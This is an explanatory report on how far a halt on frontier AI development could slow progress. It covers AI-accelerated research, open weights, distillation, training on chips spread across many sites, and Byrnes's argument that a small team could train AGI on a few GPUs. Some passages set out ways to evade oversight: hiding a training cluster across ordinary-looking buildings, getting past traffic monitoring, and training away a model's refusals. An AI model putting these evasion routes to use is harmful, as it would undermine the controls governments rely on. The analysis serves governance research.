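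METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Progress on well-defined tasks may also be a poor guide to progress on messier ones.

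Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for AI to double the pace of AI progress, it has to multiply research labour by much more than two. Capabilities depend on both training compute and methods, so if compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving methods takes both research labour and compute for experiments. If these matter about equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. To raise that rate by a factor of two to three with no extra compute, AI has to multiply labour by four to nine.

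Cotra thinks the true figure is now closer to ten, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain. These numbers are rough, and the square-root rule is an assumption.

Anthropic may instead have sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. AI could not do much AI research then. Anthropic's progress accelerated by a similar amount in late 2025, so it may have benefited from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025, but credits AI with most of the speed-up today. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot settle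 the disagreement.

METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) McCandlish likewise expects that capabilities could improve faster as AI takes over more research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

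### How much a halt would slow progress

Cotra's square-root rule also gives a rough estimate of how much losing people and chips would slow research. Suppose a strict halt, enforced by controlling chips, left half of today's research labour and a tenth of the compute for experiments. The rate of improvement would fall to √(0.5 × 0.1), or about 22%, of its previous level. The table shows how long a 500-fold fall in the compute needed would then take, with and without AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. The reductions in labour and compute are invented, and the starting rates of 3× and 6× a year assume little help from AI.

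| Conditions | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, no AI help | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Strict halt, no AI help | 25 | 16 |
| No halt, tenfold AI help | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Strict halt, tenfold AI help | 8.0 | 4.9 |

The halt makes progress 4.5 times slower whether or not AI can help with research, but it gains much less time if AI can help. If the compute needed would otherwise fall 3× a year, a halt adds almost 20 years without AI help and only about six with it. This is a reason to begin a halt before AI that can help with research is widely available.

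A rule that bound only the large companies would achieve less. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers probably use under half of the world's AI computing power, and their former researchers could take jobs elsewhere. If the rule removed a fifth of research labour and half of the compute for experiments, progress would continue at 63% of its former rate. If the compute needed had been falling 3× a year before the rule, the 16-chip group would then wait nine years instead of 5.7 without AI help.

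The real delays could be longer than these because the calculation keeps the rate of progress constant during the halt. Cotra notes that each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Developers have maintained their pace by adding people and compute every year. If neither grew, progress would slow further as the halt went on. A halt might also deprive small actors of methods that researchers can discover only by training very large models.

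Tenfold help from AI is a lot to assume for researchers outside the large companies, because they would need a model about as useful as the ones Anthropic's staff use internally. A group with 16 H100s could run only one copy of a top open model, so it would depend on discoveries made by better-equipped labs. During a halt, people outside Anthropic could not use its internal models, but they could keep using any model whose weights were already public.

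## Open weights, distillation and pooled chips

Instead of training a model from scratch on its own chips, a small actor can download a model that a larger company has published, train its own on another model's answers, steal one, or rent chips from a cloud company. All of these routes depend on large actors, so governments can affect them by controlling those actors. A firm that trains from scratch on chips it already owns is much more independent, and so is a group of people who pool their chips.

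Controls on the large actor have to come at the right time, though. A cloud company can cut off a customer during a training run, and an AI company can stop answering a suspicious user's questions. But a company that has published a model's weights can no longer control how people use them.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compares models using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. Under a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag was six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and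 GPT-5.5.

A more recent comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), puts the best open model slightly closer to the closed frontier. It places Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Government testers have found longer lags. In April, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek itself estimated three to six. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

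Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot practise on. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low for this reason and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

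Whether the lag is three months or ten matters little for a halt meant to last decades. The hardware needed to run these models matters more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the frontier within a year or less. If that still holds, a person with one GPU can run a model comparable to the best one of a year ago, at least on the tests Epoch used.

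Few small actors produce the leading open models. Most come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, though Amazon, Google and OpenAI have published weights too. In a ranking from 1 September reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. Governments could therefore cut off most of the supply of new open models by regulating a few companies, if China took part. The United States has not tried this, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer and decided against it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing new models reportedly does not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

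### What further training can add

Someone who downloads an open model can keep training it, and the original developer has already paid for the most expensive part. DeepSeek's own models give an idea of how much this can achieve. The company released V3 in December 2024 and built later models on it. Epoch AI's estimates for three of them are:

| Model | Total training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
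|---|---|---|
| V3, December 2024 | 3.3×10^24 | 133 |
| R1, May 2025 version | 4.0×10^24 | 142 |
| V3.2, December 2025 | 4.2×10^24 | 146 |

R1 took about a fifth more compute than V3 and scored nine points higher, which is slightly more than the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026. At 40% of peak speed, a firm with 1,000 H100s would need about three weeks to perform the additional 7×10^23 FLOP, and a group with 16 H100s would need about three and a half years. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, which usually uses chips less efficiently, so the real times would be longer.

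A firm that downloaded one of today's open models would probably see a smaller gain. V3 had gone through relatively little reinforcement learning, which left a lot of easy improvement, while today's best open models have been through much more. DeepSeek also knew the approach could work, because OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, a few months before R1. The compute figures also leave out failed experiments and the preparation of training data.

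### Why nobody can withdraw a published model

The weights of a top open model take a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. The copy works as well as the original, runs without contacting the publisher, and can be copied again. The publisher can remove the file from its website, but it cannot switch off the copies people already have or fix a dangerous flaw in them. Owners of those copies can also train away any tendency to refuse harmful requests.

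Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If a developer had shared the weights with only a few people, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. Regulators therefore have to act before publication, when they may not yet know what the model can do. A model that is months behind the leading ones can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes.

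Stealing a model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, except that at first only the thief has a copy. The thief can run the model on a modest cluster without needing the chips, data or researchers that produced it. A stolen model could also be better than any open one, because companies keep their strongest models private for a time. The thief would not automatically get the methods needed to build a successor, but could train the stolen model further or use it to do research. Even if a halt began before anyone had trained an AGI, the most capable existing models would need protection until it ended.

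### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the useful answers and trains the student to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a typical case. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then trained Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

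This last training step takes very little compute. Training uses roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through all the examples would take about 2×10^19 FLOP, or about an hour on 16 H100s. Alibaba needed roughly 8×10^24 FLOP to train the original model, over 300,000 times as much. The small group can do the last step only because Alibaba had already paid to train the student model and OpenAI the teacher.

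A student model trained only to imitate its teacher does not surpass it. Suppose the teacher gives answer y with probability p(y) and the student gives it with probability q(y). Training reduces −Σ p(y) log q(y), which is lowest when q equals p, so a perfect student gives each answer with the same probability as the teacher. A developer can do better if it can check answers. For example, if a teacher solves only 30% of a set of maths problems, the developer can train the student on only the correct solutions, and the student may then solve similar problems more reliably than the teacher. This selection is much harder for tasks whose answers are difficult to check.

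Student models usually learn only some of the teacher's abilities. AsiaOne reports that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller, cheaper system, but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too much on distillation would end up depending on other people's breakthroughs.

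Moonshot's Kimi K3 may be an example of these limits. AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 could not solve the hardest levels of an exploit-development test and suggests distillation may be the reason. However, a shortage of compute or specialised training data could produce the same weakness.

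### How much distillation explains China's progress

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy and "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

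China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). AsiaOne quotes a US official as saying Washington believes distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, describing distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

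The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. At least eight of the twelve came out after V3's original release, so they cannot have contributed to its $5.6 million training run. DeepSeek could still have used the newer models for later versions and the older ones for the original V3.

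DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens, so even several billion distilled tokens would be well under a thousandth of the total. That is too few to have replaced the first stage of training, which takes most of the compute. They could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when a developer uses a much smaller amount of carefully chosen data to teach a model to reason or write software.

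Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough comparison between a leader and a follower. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150. It took about 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, roughly an eleventh of the estimated 6.6×10^25 for GPT-5. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, ordinary algorithmic progress explains a factor of about 2.3 over that period, leaving a factor of about five. Distillation might account for some of this, but so might good engineering at Moonshot, more training aimed at public tests, or an error in the GPT-5 estimate, which Epoch labels speculative.

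Distillation probably helped, but the public evidence does not show that it was the main cause. A better test would come if American companies managed to block it. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, expects distilled models' abilities to prove fragile as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind. If the lag stays the same, Chinese companies depended less on American models than US officials believe.

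A halt would limit distillation much as successful blocking would, but more slowly. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models, and followers could keep distilling them, but there would be no better models to distill.

### Training on scattered chips

Pooling chips is a way to train a model without a large data centre. In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they average the weight changes each group has computed, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 5 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, this means sending at least 10 gigabytes per step. That takes 0.2 seconds over a 400-gigabit data-centre link, but 80 seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection. If a step takes only a few seconds to compute, chips connected over the internet spend nearly all their time waiting.

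DiLoCo, a method developed at Google DeepMind, avoids most of this waiting by letting each group, called a learner, train alone for H steps before it shares anything. If θ is the shared set of weights at the start and θₘ is what learner m has after H steps, the average change across M learners is

Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ).

The system uses Δ to update the shared weights, sends the result back to every learner, and starts again. With H = 24, the learners exchange the weights once every 24 steps. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so the connection never has to carry the whole model at once.

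Both versions still make fast learners wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by having learners send fragments to a central program that combines whatever has arrived. The method needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary training and matched its results on tests of models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

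Some of their other experiments are relevant to people pooling whatever chips they can find. When they combined two generations of Google's chips, the slowest learners ran 18% behind the fastest. Ignoring slow learners entirely made the model worse, but a short wait before each update restored its quality. When the number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for part of another run, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the usual time, compared with 80% for ordinary training. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo did 88% of the useful work it would have done without failures, compared with 58% for ordinary training.

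Google ran these experiments with small models on its own chips. Other groups have trained larger models over the public internet. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips on three continents, at about 83% of the efficiency the chips would have had without the delays. Anyone with suitable hardware could take part in Covenant-72B, one of the largest public runs of 2026. The table compares these runs with conventional ones. The first three FLOP figures assume six FLOP per parameter per token, and the last two are Epoch AI's estimates.

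| Model | Where the chips were | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Decoupled DiLoCo run | Google | 5 billion | 3×10^22 | 0.03% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Three continents | 10 billion | 6×10^22 | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B | Public internet | 72 billion | 5×10^23 | 0.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Conventional training | 1 trillion | 5.8×10^24 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | Conventional training | Not published | 6.6×10^25 | 66% |

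Training Covenant-72B took about a twelfth as much compute as training Kimi K2.5, and about 1/200 of 10^26 FLOP. The communication methods may work at a much larger scale, and Douillard and colleagues found that their method performed better relative to ordinary training as models grew. But anyone pooling chips would still have to find enough of them.

Memory makes this harder. In DiLoCo, each learner needs a complete copy of the model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips also store records of recent changes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes, enough for about 80 billion parameters. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 200 H100s at every site. Hobbyists with one GPU each could not take part unless they split the model between their homes, which would greatly increase communication again.

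Pooling also does not reduce the number of chips a project needs. A run of 10^26 FLOP would keep 500 groups with 16 H100s each busy for a year, even if they lost nothing to slow connections. At INTELLECT-1's efficiency, it would take 600 groups. The chips for 500 groups would cost about $250 million at 2025 prices. A public project might recruit that many participants today, but a project during a halt would have to recruit them in secret. With that many groups, even a small chance of each one exposing the project would make exposure very likely.

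A firm or a covert state programme has more to gain from these methods than a crowd of volunteers does. It could divide 10,000 chips among ten ordinary-looking buildings, each with enough memory for a very large model, and everyone involved would work for the same employer. Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, although he thinks a competent adversary might evade the traffic checks.

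### Catching up and going past

Copying the leading companies' models is a poor way to overtake those companies while they keep improving them. Open models are several months behind the best models when they are released, and a distilled model is trained on the outputs of one that its owner is already working to replace. A thief could catch up by stealing an unreleased model, but would fall behind again without the ability to improve it.

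A halt that bound only the leading companies would change this. At their recent pace, the best followers would catch up within about a year. They would then have nobody to copy, but they could build on existing models. The improvement from V3 to R1 was slightly larger than the gap between open and closed models in early 2026, and a firm with 1,000 H100s could supply the additional compute that improvement took. Such a firm could therefore overtake the halted leaders by training open weights further, even if the same work would have left it behind had the leaders kept advancing.

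Independent training on pooled chips could also surpass the frontier, but only with thousands of chips. A group with 16 H100s can run a top open model and teach it new skills, but to improve the model's general abilities as much as DeepSeek did, it would need methods that use much less compute.

Companies like DeepSeek and Moonshot, which already have the chips and staff, are the most likely to pass the leaders during such a halt. If the halt covered them too, smaller firms would still have the weights that were public when it began. Each new open model released before then therefore gives smaller firms a better starting point.

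## Whether a small team could find a far cheaper method

A small firm that continues training an open-weight model still depends on a larger company having paid to train the original. Small actors would be much harder to stop if AGI came from a new kind of algorithm that needed very little compute. A few researchers could then build it from scratch on chips they already owned.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, makes a detailed case for this in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks training an AGI will take "something like one consumer gaming GPU". He hopes nobody works out how to do it soon, because he expects the result to be dangerous.

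### Byrnes's argument

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The human brain learns with an algorithm that is very powerful and fairly simple.
2. Language models use a different algorithm, and no improvement will turn them into AGI.
3. An AI with something like the brain's algorithm would need very little compute to train.
4. Such an AI could go from unimpressive to superhuman with very little further work.

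Byrnes's evidence for a simple, powerful algorithm is the cortex, the brain's outer layer. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. Even if other parts of the brain matter too, the instructions for building the whole brain have to fit in the genome, which is fairly small. People with this one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how the cortex works, and their simulations can't do anything useful, so the algorithm is still undiscovered.

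Language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but not far past it. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he argues that imitation cannot teach a model to keep learning for itself as people do. His test of AGI is whether an AI could start a company and grow it to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help.

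Byrnes expects superintelligence to take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once a brain-like AI does anything impressive. He compares this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but raising it from there to far above every human takes little extra work. He thinks going from the first impressive result to superintelligence would take two years at most, and might happen within a single training run.

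His argument does not require the field to be neglected, and he notes that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex. But he expects the successful line of research to look niche until shortly before it succeeds. He guesses, with little confidence, that success will take 5 to 25 years.

### A lifetime of brain activity in FLOP

Byrnes had already estimated the brain's computing speed in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second. Counting one FLOP per signal gives at most 10^14 FLOP/s. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, performs about 8.3×10^13 FLOP/s.

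He considers 10^14 a very conservative upper bound, because software can often do a machine's job without copying every detail of it. For example, a programmer who wanted to imitate the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console, perfectly needed a PC with a processor running about 1,000 times as fast as the console's. Less faithful programs had played the same games well enough on PCs only about eight times as fast.

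A brain working at 10^14 FLOP/s does about 10^23 FLOP in thirty years (about 9.5×10^8 seconds). A group with 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do as much computation in about half a year.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. Byrnes adapted his figure from a study by Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for up to ten times as many signals per second and for 1 to 100 FLOP per signal. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3×10^17 FLOP/s for running a human-level AGI five years after its first demonstration.

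| Assumed speed (FLOP/s) | FLOP in 30 years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 17 days |
| 10^14, Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 6 months |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 10^17, the top of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 470 years |
| 3×10^17, the Metaculus median | 3×10^26 | 1,400 years |

At the top of Carlsmith's range, thirty years of brain activity takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so the small team has no advantage. Byrnes expects an AGI to need less compute than his own upper bound, at most a thousandth of what GPT-4's training used. That is 2×10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could do in about five weeks.

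### What the estimate leaves out

Counting only one lifetime leaves out evolution, which tested brain designs over hundreds of millions of years. A programmer who doesn't know the design has to find it. Byrnes thinks a small team could work out most of the design's details by trial and error, because the genome can specify only a limited number of them.

A research team also needs compute for experiments that fail. OpenAI used about a tenth of its 2024 research compute for final training runs. If a small team's final run took up the same share, its total would rise to about 10^24 FLOP, which would take the group with 16 H100s about five years.

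Memory could be a bigger problem. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores at most 10 gigabytes of information, but raised this to 100 after a reader mentioned people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Two H100s can hold 100 gigabytes. But if an AGI needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, it would need 100 terabytes, which would fill 1,250 H100s. Jacob Cannell, who has also written on the subject, told Byrnes that training would take about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required. That would put the project out of reach for a group with 16 chips, though not for a firm.

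The chips must also read their memory fast enough. An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read 100 gigabytes ten times a second if the card could hold that much. Byrnes thinks reading speed is probably not a problem, since people seem to use only a small part of what they know at any moment.

The estimate also assumes that an AGI would learn with as little computation as a person does. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes cites Holden Karnofsky's estimate that training an AI takes several hundred million times as much computation as running it for a year. At a ratio of 300 million, an AGI that ran at 10^14 FLOP/s would take about 10^30 FLOP to train, which no company can afford today. Byrnes's figure of 10^14 is therefore evidence that a small actor could run an AGI. Concluding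 that it could also train one requires the further assumption that the new algorithm would learn as efficiently as a brain.

### Learning from less data

People seem to learn from much less data than AI does, which might suggest that the brain has a far better algorithm, but *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair. For example, a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads. But the teenager has already spent almost two decades learning how objects and people behave, and has a brain with far more synapses than a car's computer has parameters.

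AI can also learn from little data, but usually has to do more computing to make up for it. EfficientZero V2 builds a model of a video game and uses it to plan its moves. On a set of 26 Atari games, its average score beat the human baseline after two hours of play. However, it did badly at some games that require long exploration, such as Private Eye, where it scored 100 points and the human baseline is about 70,000.

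The article concludes that training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times the computing power of the best consumer GPU. This is a serious objection to the idea that one person could build AGI at home, but a much weaker one to the idea that a firm could. A firm with 1,000 H100s has well over 1,000 times the computing power of a consumer GPU, so it could train an AGI that needs little more than that minimum.

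Byrnes replied in the comments that his estimate rests mainly on how much computing the brain does, not on how little data it needs. He also pointed out that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, even though vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches most brains. This weakens the idea that children make up for hearing few words by seeing so much. But it doesn't settle how much computing the brain does, which the two sides most need to agree on.

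### The basement scenario before and after scaling

Byrnes was updating an older idea. Ten or twenty years ago, Yudkowsky and others described a small team whose AI would improve itself to superintelligence within days, weeks or months, using very little compute. People called this "a brain in a box in a basement". Yudkowsky once said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually get AGI running on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Byrnes's version doesn't depend on the AI improving itself, because he thinks the new algorithm would be powerful enough without that.

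*AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a different route to a similar outcome, in which a very large number of people might be able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. Asya Bergal worried that this was especially likely if safe AGI was much harder to build, if software limited progress more than compute did, if individuals' computing power grew quickly, and if organisations could not keep their methods secret. Her scenario does not need a new kind of algorithm. She had noticed that small teams were already reproducing large organisations' results with far fewer resources.

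The success of ever larger language models made the basement scenario seem outdated. AI became useful and attracted enormous investment long before AGI, which the scenario gave no reason to expect. In a comment on Byrnes's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt treated this as about two-to-one evidence for gradual progress. By that estimate, someone who had given the basement scenario a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) should lower it to about 11% (odds of 1 to 8). That is a modest change, and Byrnes would make a smaller one because he thinks language models are not on the path to AGI.

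Followers still match the leaders within months, as Bergal observed, but the closest followers are companies with thousands of chips. Her expectation about secrecy has held up less well, because leading developers now guard their methods carefully.

### Whether the large companies would get there first

A frontier developer that heard about a promising new algorithm could test it with far more chips than its inventors had. Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) predicts that if language models stopped improving, the leading companies would try the alternatives they already knew about and quickly scale up whatever worked. Some of these companies are already looking for new methods. Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* quotes OpenAI's chief executive as betting that there is another architecture to find that would be as big an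 advance as the transformer.

Greenblatt expects early versions of any new method to be inefficient and to work first on large clusters. He thinks somebody with far more chips would have used the method to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. He also doubts that the step from human-level to superhuman would be small. He estimates from AlphaZero that going from a skilled human's level to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If human-level AGI took the group with 16 H100s half a year, a superhuman version would take 15 to 150 years with the same methods.

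Two years earlier, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes had addressed the idea that the first AGI would run on one of the largest clusters. He pointed out that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on large ones. A start-up or university group that found the algorithm might improve it on its own machines instead of adapting it to run on thousands of chips and looking for investors.

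Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents will go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group builds powerful AI. This scenario is narrower than Byrnes's, which allows two years. Greenblatt also excludes the case in which other groups hold back for a long time, for example because of government rules. A halt on the large companies would create that case, and would prevent them from developing a new algorithm first, as they might well do in an open race.

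Some discoveries require large experiments. Researchers took until 2022 to correct a mistake about how to divide compute between model size and training data, partly because finding it required many expensive training runs. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes answers that an algorithm needing little compute would let researchers test ideas much faster than language models do. This is true if such an algorithm exists, but it gives no independent reason to think that one does.

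### How soon somebody might find it

The brain has existed for a very long time without anybody learning to copy it, so we can infer little from its existence about when somebody will. Byrnes argues that a valuable idea can go undiscovered for a long time even if it is simple. One of his examples is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. It confused researchers for decades, until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it.

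Progress may be faster now partly because it has become cheap to run experiments that use as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime. Greenblatt estimated in 2025 that a training run of roughly that size, 3×10^23 FLOP, cost about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. Even so, he gave only about a 20% chance of AGI within ten years if progress with language models stalled.

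Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If T years have passed since the last breakthrough of a certain size, the chance of another within the next t years is t/(T + t). The transformer appeared nine years ago, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and a 50% chance within nine. But the rule doesn't predict what the next breakthrough will be like. The transformer led to much larger training runs, and the next breakthrough might too.

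Another of Byrnes's critics argues that evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, so an incomplete copy of the brain's algorithm should also work, though less well, and give people some warning. Byrnes replies that language models can already do whatever an incomplete copy could do, so nobody would give it much attention until it was nearly finished.

### Whether language models are missing anything

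Byrnes's claim that language models will never become AGI is harder to defend now than when he made it. He predicted that they would help researchers find the new algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do. AI now proves famous conjectures and writes most of the code at some leading companies.

In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes argued that mathematicians could understand AI's mathematical results, such as one on the unit distance conjecture in geometry, using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from nothing and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. He still believed that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever".

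Others expect language models to acquire this ability. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Amodei thinks continual learning may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that models will get much of the benefit just by keeping better notes and using long documents better. A model with good notes might still fall short of what Byrnes has in mind, but it might be good enough to run a company.

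If language models become AGI, Byrnes will have been wrong about them, but a much cheaper algorithm could still exist. AI systems doing research might find it sooner than human researchers would.

### What would change the odds

The clearest evidence for Byrnes's view would be a program that learned from scratch, on a few GPUs, to do something that only people can do now. It might explore virtual worlds for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours, which he says no existing algorithm can do. Or a group of such programs might invent a grammatical language without having encountered one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. A less dramatic sign would be a small program that mastered games like Private Eye without human examples.

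The basement scenario would become less likely if researchers achieved the same things only with thousands of chips, or if evidence showed that the brain's abilities depend on storing something in every synapse. If a language model built a billion-dollar company by itself, that would refute Byrnes's view of language models and make a small team less likely to be first.

A few more years without any sign of the new algorithm would count only slightly against his prediction, because he expects almost no warning. This makes the prediction hard to test, and much of it rests on his own judgement about how the brain works. One can reasonably consider his scenario unlikely, but nobody has good grounds for ruling it out over several decades.

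### Why controls on large companies do so little here

The usual reasons for regulating computing power would not apply if a few GPUs were enough. People had bought about 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, mostly for gaming. Byrnes expects that once the new method is known, tens of thousands of actors will be able to train a superintelligence. If 10,000 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 63%.

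Controls on large companies might even help the search, because researchers who lost their jobs there could move to work that needs few chips. Byrnes also worries that people looking for alternatives to language models can present their work as the safe option, and that campaigners for a pause may believe them. He thinks a ban on small experiments is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

A halt could still delay AGI. Byrnes guessed that the new algorithm would take 5 to 25 years to find, which means between 2030 and 2050 if we count from 2025. If language models would otherwise become AGI in 2028, stopping the companies that train them would delay AGI by 2 to 22 years, as long as the halt did not speed up the search for the new algorithm.

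It also matters whether a small team would need ten chips or a thousand. A team that needed only ten could work almost anywhere, and neither company rules nor chip controls would be likely to stop it. If Cannell is right that training would take about 1,000 GPUs, rules for large companies alone still wouldn't cover the team, but chip controls might.

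## Attempts to restrain the large developers

Stopping the companies that train language models could delay AGI by years, if those models lead to AGI and someone can make the companies stop. Nobody attempted a halt in 2026, but the US government took two leading models off the market, OpenAI twice suspended some of its training, and the heads of rival companies asked for limits on their own industry.

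### The order of 12 June

In April, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. It later released a weaker version, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

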